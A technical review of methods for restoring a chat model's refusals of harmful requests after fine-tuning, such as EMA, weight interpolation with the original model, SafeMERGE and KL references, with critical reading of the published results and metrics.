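Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. This happened when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The original model still refuses such requests, so merging its weights into the fine-tuned model is a natural way to restore the refusals.

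How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the model and the data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts fell in 15 of 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly data lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Code data barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%.

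Part of the reason may be that models learn refusals as stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful prompts, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". They also found that the gradient on the output layer's weights had a norm of 59 when the target answer was a fixed refusal, 54 when it was an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7 when it was a natural answer explaining what was wrong with the particular request. A stock refusal therefore resembles a memorised sentence, which is quick to learn and easy to overwrite.

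Natural refusals survived further fine-tuning somewhat better than stock refusals, but not well. After safety training, Mistral-7B gave harmful responses to 24% of test prompts if it had learned stock refusals and to 11% if it had learned natural ones. After further fine-tuning, these rates rose to 87% and 70%.

Kim and colleagues found another sign that refusals are fragile when they added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The noise destroyed the model's refusals at a level where its general ability was declining only slowly. If refusals depend on a narrow region of weight space, moving the weights modestly back towards the original model could restore many refusals with little loss of performance on the new task.

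### The EMA results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The best-known evidence for using an EMA to protect refusals also comes from Kim and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and on Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. They measured general usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model scores out of 10.

| Training data | Method | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench |
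|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Plain fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned training settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Replay of safety data | 4.81% | 4.30 |
| Dolly | EMA | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Plain fine-tuning | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned training settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Replay of safety data | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Alpaca | EMA | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Better settings for the learning rate, batch size and similar choices account for 86% of the improvement from plain fine-tuning to the EMA on Dolly, and 67% on Alpaca. The remaining gap on Dolly is ten of the 520 requests, and the tuned model scored higher than the EMA on MT-Bench. The case for the EMA is stronger on Alpaca, where it beat the tuned settings on both measures.

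The EMA also reduced compliance with harmful requests in two other models fine-tuned on Dolly, from 63% to 3% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49% to 2% in Phi-3, a Microsoft model with about 3 billion parameters. It gave less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. On one test set, the EMA version of Llama still complied with 37% of the jailbreaks and the EMA version of Qwen with 71%.

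MT-Bench is an imperfect measure of adaptation here because Llama-2-7B-Chat could hold a conversation before the fine-tuning. A model that learned nothing from Dolly might still do well in both columns. The results table has no row for the original model, so it doesn't show how much of each MT-Bench score came from the new training.

### What the method averaged

The published formula, an ordinary shadow average with decay η, can't easily explain these results.

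Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in describing their experiments, but in their ablation, which varies one setting at a time, the 2.70% result is listed under η = 0.25. Even with the larger value, less than a millionth of the original model remains in the average after ten steps, and one pass through Dolly takes at least 900. The average trails the working weights by about a third of a step, so it is practically the same model that plain fine-tuning produces.

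Two other readings don't help much. If the average replaced the working weights after every step, it would only lower the learning rate by a quarter. If η were instead the share of the *new* weights, the smallest η would give the slowest average and should protect refusals best, but in the ablation it protected them worst among the averages updated at every step.

Alternatively, each update may have mixed a share η of the original model into the working weights, as SFA does. The paper gives this reading some support, since its introduction recommends "momentum updates with the original model parameters" and its conclusion uses similar language. As with SFA, the fixed reference would limit how far the model can move. If every training step moves the weights the same distance in the same direction, and a merge happens every k steps, the limit is k(1−η)/η steps from the original.

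The table compares the two readings with the ablation on Dolly. The last two columns are calculations, in units of one training step.

| η | Steps between updates | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench | Lag of a shadow average | Distance from a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 3.29 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.70% | 4.33 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.12% | 3.56 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 12.69% | 3.51 | 3.3 | 30 |
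| 0.01 | 1 | 10.19% | 4.00 | 0.01 | 99 |

A shadow average would lag the working weights by at most about three steps, so all five rows should look like plain fine-tuning, with harmful compliance near 16%. The fixed reference does much better. Harmful compliance rises with the calculated distance from the original model in every row except the last.

The fixed reference can't explain the MT-Bench scores, though. Models three steps and one and a half steps from the original should both behave almost exactly like it, yet one scored 4.33 and the other 3.29. The appendix gives the optimiser settings but doesn't specify the averaging, and the paper doesn't link to any code. A fixed reference is therefore only a plausible reading.

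The ambiguity matters because a developer who follows the published formula with η = 0.25 will release a model very close to the plain fine-tuned one, with little reason to expect better refusals.

A separate experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues mixed the original weights into a finished model, varying the original's share from 0 to one half. At one half (α = 0.5), they report harmful compliance of under 3% and fairly steady MT-Bench scores. (The paper says "reduced ASR by less than 3%", where ASR is the rate of harmful compliance, but "by" is presumably a slip for "to".) A single merge after training thus gave about the same protection as the EMA, and anyone can reproduce the procedure.

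They also tried a penalty on large weight changes. Harmful compliance was still 14.42% on Dolly and 18.46% on Alpaca, hardly better than with plain fine-tuning. This result is weak evidence against keeping the model near a fixed reference, because the paper doesn't state the penalty's strength and a weak penalty would do little.

### Limits of refusal scores

The compliance rates in the two tables above come from a search for key phrases, although Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers of Qwen and Phi-3 and the responses to jailbreaks. The search counts an answer as safe if it contains any item from a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!", so harmful instructions that mention that the activity is illegal would pass. The search can also count safe answers as harmful. As an example of good behaviour, Kim and colleagues print their EMA model's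 answer to a request for a guide to spreading fake news. The model replies that the user can't do this and explains why fake news is harmful. The answer contains none of the listed phrases, so the search would count it as harmful.

GPT-4o also rated the harm in the Llama model's answers from 1 to 5. On Dolly, the average was 1.59 for plain fine-tuning, 1.34 for tuned settings and 1.02 for the EMA. The two measures agree, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the phrase list.

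A model's measured refusal rate can also depend on the benchmark. Seth and colleagues found that one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model refused 80% of harmful prompts on one benchmark and 22% on another. After they fine-tuned another model on loan decisions, its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell by only 4 percentage points, but it no longer refused any of the adversarial prompts about fair lending. Developers who merge a model to restore refusals should therefore test for harms specific to its intended use.

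Automatic judges can mislabel a broken model's answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The fine-tuned model then answered many safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these answers as unsafe. Merged models carry a similar risk because some mixtures repeat text endlessly.

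Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the new task and only then compare safety. In most of their runs, harmful answers became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common, while accuracy kept rising. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the final level of harm was close to the original model's. A merge tested after one pass might therefore appear to repair damage that further ordinary training would have undone.

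Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the lower of two learning rates, where longer training reduced harmful compliance from 15.56% to 8.56%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can cause surprisingly large changes in safety scores, so small differences between methods need particularly careful interpretation.

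### Merging with the original chat model

The clearest evidence that averaging can protect refusals comes from Farn and colleagues, who applied endpoint interpolation to three chat models and four tasks. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, using three random seeds, and tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose α by performance on held-out examples of the new task, not by safety tests, so any improvement in refusals was a by-product.

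The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harmful compliance is the percentage of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI that a model complied with. The original model complied with 1.2% of them.

| Task | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | Harmful compliance, fine-tuned | Harmful compliance, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
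| Medical advice | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

In all four tasks, the merged model did better than the fine-tuned one on both measures. Across all three models, merging reduced harmful compliance on HEx-PHI in ten of twelve cases and raised the task score in nine. Merging raised harmful compliance from 8.1% to 9.4% in the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model fine-tuned for tool use, but the other exceptions were small. The original Qwen model had complied with 9.1% of harmful requests, so here merging brought back a weakness that fine-tuning had reduced.

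The task scores are higher than the quadratic formula allows if the fine-tuned model is at the minimum for the new task. One explanation is that fine-tuning had gone slightly too far. Farn and colleagues had already cut most of the runs short after finding that the models performed better earlier in training.

Merging also helped with general ability. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct made it worse at following detailed instructions, particularly when the training data was reasoning or medical, and merging brought this ability close to its original level. This matters because a merge could in theory restore refusals by making the model more reluctant to answer anything, which would make it worse at following instructions.

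In the medical results, the model merged by spherical interpolation had a slightly higher task score than the straight-line merge (0.579 compared with 0.574), but it complied with 24% of the harmful instructions instead of 4%. The comparison is sensitive to α, and each method had its own, so spherical interpolation may simply have kept more of the new training. Anyone who cares about refusals should measure them as well as task score when choosing α, since task score alone can miss a large difference in compliance.

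The baselines in this study were weaker than they look. One was weight decay, which with LoRA shrinks the adapter and so pulls the model towards the original. The strongest decay Farn and colleagues tried is calculated to shrink each adapter matrix by only about 2.5% over 500 steps, so it could hardly have protected the original model. On the reasoning task, the runs with decay complied with 15% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 4% for plain fine-tuning. Decay this mild is unlikely to have caused such a large difference, which suggests either that the runs differed in some other way or that the safety scores were unstable. A lower learning rate would have been a more useful baseline.

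### Merging only some layers

Merging the whole model partly reverses harmless changes along with harmful ones. To avoid this, *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only the layers that seem to have become unsafe. It uses the difference between the weights of the chat model and those of its base model as a rough guide to what safety training changed, then measures how closely each layer's new LoRA update aligns with that difference. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, it mixes the layer with one from a second model. The fine-tuned model's share of the mix is typically 0.7 or 0.8.

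The second model is a copy of the predecessor, fine-tuned on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Making it takes a little extra training and requires safety data, but the same copy can be used for many tasks.

The table gives two of their eight main comparisons. PubMedQA contains questions about medical research, and the harmful answers are responses to prompts from the DirectHarm benchmark.

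| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, PubMedQA accuracy | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 5.0% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 72.6% | 12.5% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Whole model merged with original | 64.5% | 8.1% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.2% | 8.1% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept almost all of the new ability in both cases, while the whole-model merge kept only about half. By contrast, Farn and colleagues' whole-model merges usually lost nothing on the new task.

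The difference may come from how Djuhera and colleagues ran the simpler merge. Taken literally, their formula adds 0.5 times the original weights to the full fine-tuned weights, which would make all the weights about 50% larger and probably ruin the model. The merged models worked, so the experiment probably used a different mixture, but the paper doesn't make clear which one. Farn and colleagues also chose α separately for each task, whereas this baseline used a single setting throughout. The table is therefore weak evidence against merging a whole model with its predecessor.

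SafeMERGE has an advantage over plain interpolation when the original model is not very safe. Its version of Qwen gave fewer harmful answers than the original, which interpolation is unlikely to achieve because it mixes in only the original's behaviour.

In one ablation, Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by distance in weight space instead of direction. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and the model gave twice as many harmful answers. So distance doesn't reliably show which changes do harm. This is also relevant to averaging in general, because a uniform merge doesn't separate harmful changes from the rest.

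### Comparing repairs under one protocol

Seth and colleagues built a software library, SafeTune, to compare repairs on the same damaged models. SafeTune includes the merge that Farn and colleagues studied, but its four illustrative comparisons use a related method, task arithmetic, to represent repairs made directly to the weights. This method adds a "safety vector", the difference between a model given extra safety training and the same model without it. The other two methods in the comparisons require more training. One repeats the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, and the other trains the finished model to stop giving harmful answers.

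| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

The figures are refusal rates on harmful prompts. Editing the weights takes seconds and was enough when the damage was mild. When the damage was heavier, editing recovered most of the loss, but the methods with more training raised refusals much further. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

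A refusal rate far above the original model's is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Merging with the earlier model aims to recover the original balance between refusing and helping. The comparison would be more informative if it showed how often each method leads to refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Ability on the task can also collapse, as when one repair in the library reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero.

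### A moving reference in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes its own protection against forgetting. Training maximises

average reward − c · KL(model ‖ reference)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The penalty resembles SFA's pull towards a fixed checkpoint, except that it acts on the model's outputs instead of directly on its weights.

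*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the frozen copy with an EMA of the weights being trained. Two methods from 2024, TR-DPO and WARP, had already done this. Replacing the frozen copy gives the model more freedom to improve but removes the limit on how far it can drift.

A simplified version of their equations shows why. When two models are close, the KL divergence grows with the square of the gap between their weights, so the penalty's pull is proportional to the gap. Consider one direction in weight space. Suppose that the reward pushes the model a distance p at each step, and that the penalty removes a fraction q of the gap between the model and its reference. With an EMA of decay β as the reference, the gap changes by the rule

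gap(t+1) = (β − q) · gap(t) + p

It settles at p/(1 − β + q). The gap then stays constant, but the model doesn't stop, because the reference is moving too. Both continue at a speed of

(1 − β) · p/(1 − β + q)

A frozen reference is the case β = 1. The gap then settles at p/q and the speed is zero.

The table uses p = 1, q = 0.01 and β = 0.99, and gives the calculated distance from the starting model.

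| Steps | No penalty | EMA reference | Frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 72 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 100 |

The two references have similar effects in a short run, but in a long one the EMA reference only halves the speed of the drift, much as a lower learning rate would. A slower average delays the drift but doesn't prevent it. Real runs should drift less than this, because the reward pushes the model less as it learns the task.

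The penalty can also be too strong. Zhang and Ba show that the gap starts to oscillate if q exceeds β in any direction, and grows without limit if q exceeds 1 + β.

Even a frozen reference may do little to preserve refusals if the training prompts contain no harmful requests, because training normally calculates the KL divergence on the model's answers to those prompts. If the prompts are all mathematics problems, a change in the weights that alters only the answers to harmful requests has a q close to zero, so neither reference prevents it. Interpolating the weights afterwards does reduce this change, because it reduces every change in the weights, whichever prompts are affected.

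Zhang and Ba tested the EMA reference together with a more accurate way to estimate the KL divergence. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A 3-billion-parameter model that could use a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. These results measure adaptation, and they don't show what the EMA contributed alone because the two changes were tested together.

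On mathematics, the EMA reference also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. This result is slightly more relevant to retention, because reinforcement learning can narrow the variety of a model's answers and the EMA reference doesn't seem to have made that worse. It doesn't measure refusals or unrelated knowledge.

### Interpolating after reinforcement learning

Researchers call the loss of other abilities during training on human preferences the "alignment tax". Lin and colleagues studied endpoint interpolation as a remedy, mixing the models from before and after reinforcement learning. WARP uses an EMA as the moving reference during training and also interpolates towards the starting model at the end.

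The combination makes sense given the calculation above, because the EMA lets the model move far enough to reach a high reward, and interpolation then moves it part of the way back to the starting model. But interpolation only shortens the distance by a constant factor. With α = 0.5, the model that had moved 5,025 units in 10,000 steps would still be about 2,500 units away, 25 times as far as with the frozen reference. A long run may therefore need a smaller α, and it has a greater risk of a barrier between the two models.

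Some reinforcement learning may not need this repair. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* studies training with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by whether a program can confirm they are correct, and concludes that this training maintains safety guardrails. A developer should test refusals before and after such a run, and merge only if refusals have weakened.

### Frozen and moving teachers

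A reference can also act as a teacher, with the new model trained to match its outputs on chosen prompts. A teacher that is an EMA of the new model can drift along with it, as an EMA reference can, whereas a frozen predecessor stays fixed.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested a frozen teacher on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 prompts (350 harmful and 150 harmless) to each task's 5,000 examples. In one version, the model trained on suitable written answers to these prompts, a form of replay. In another, it learned to match the original model's output scores on the same text.

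The table shows how the final Mistral model differed from the original, in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

| Method | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the frozen original | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Training on written answers made the model comply far less often with harmful requests, but also made it refuse many more harmless ones. Using the frozen teacher kept both rates near their starting points. The methods differed in the same way on Llama.

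The frozen teacher did better on retention because it changed the original behaviour least, but it didn't produce the safer model. A drop of 51 points means that the original Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests, and the teacher preserved most of that compliance. Interpolation also preserves the earlier model's unsafe behaviour, though unlike a teacher it needs no prompts. Developers can use either method to protect refusals if the earlier model already refuses well, but otherwise they need new safety training.
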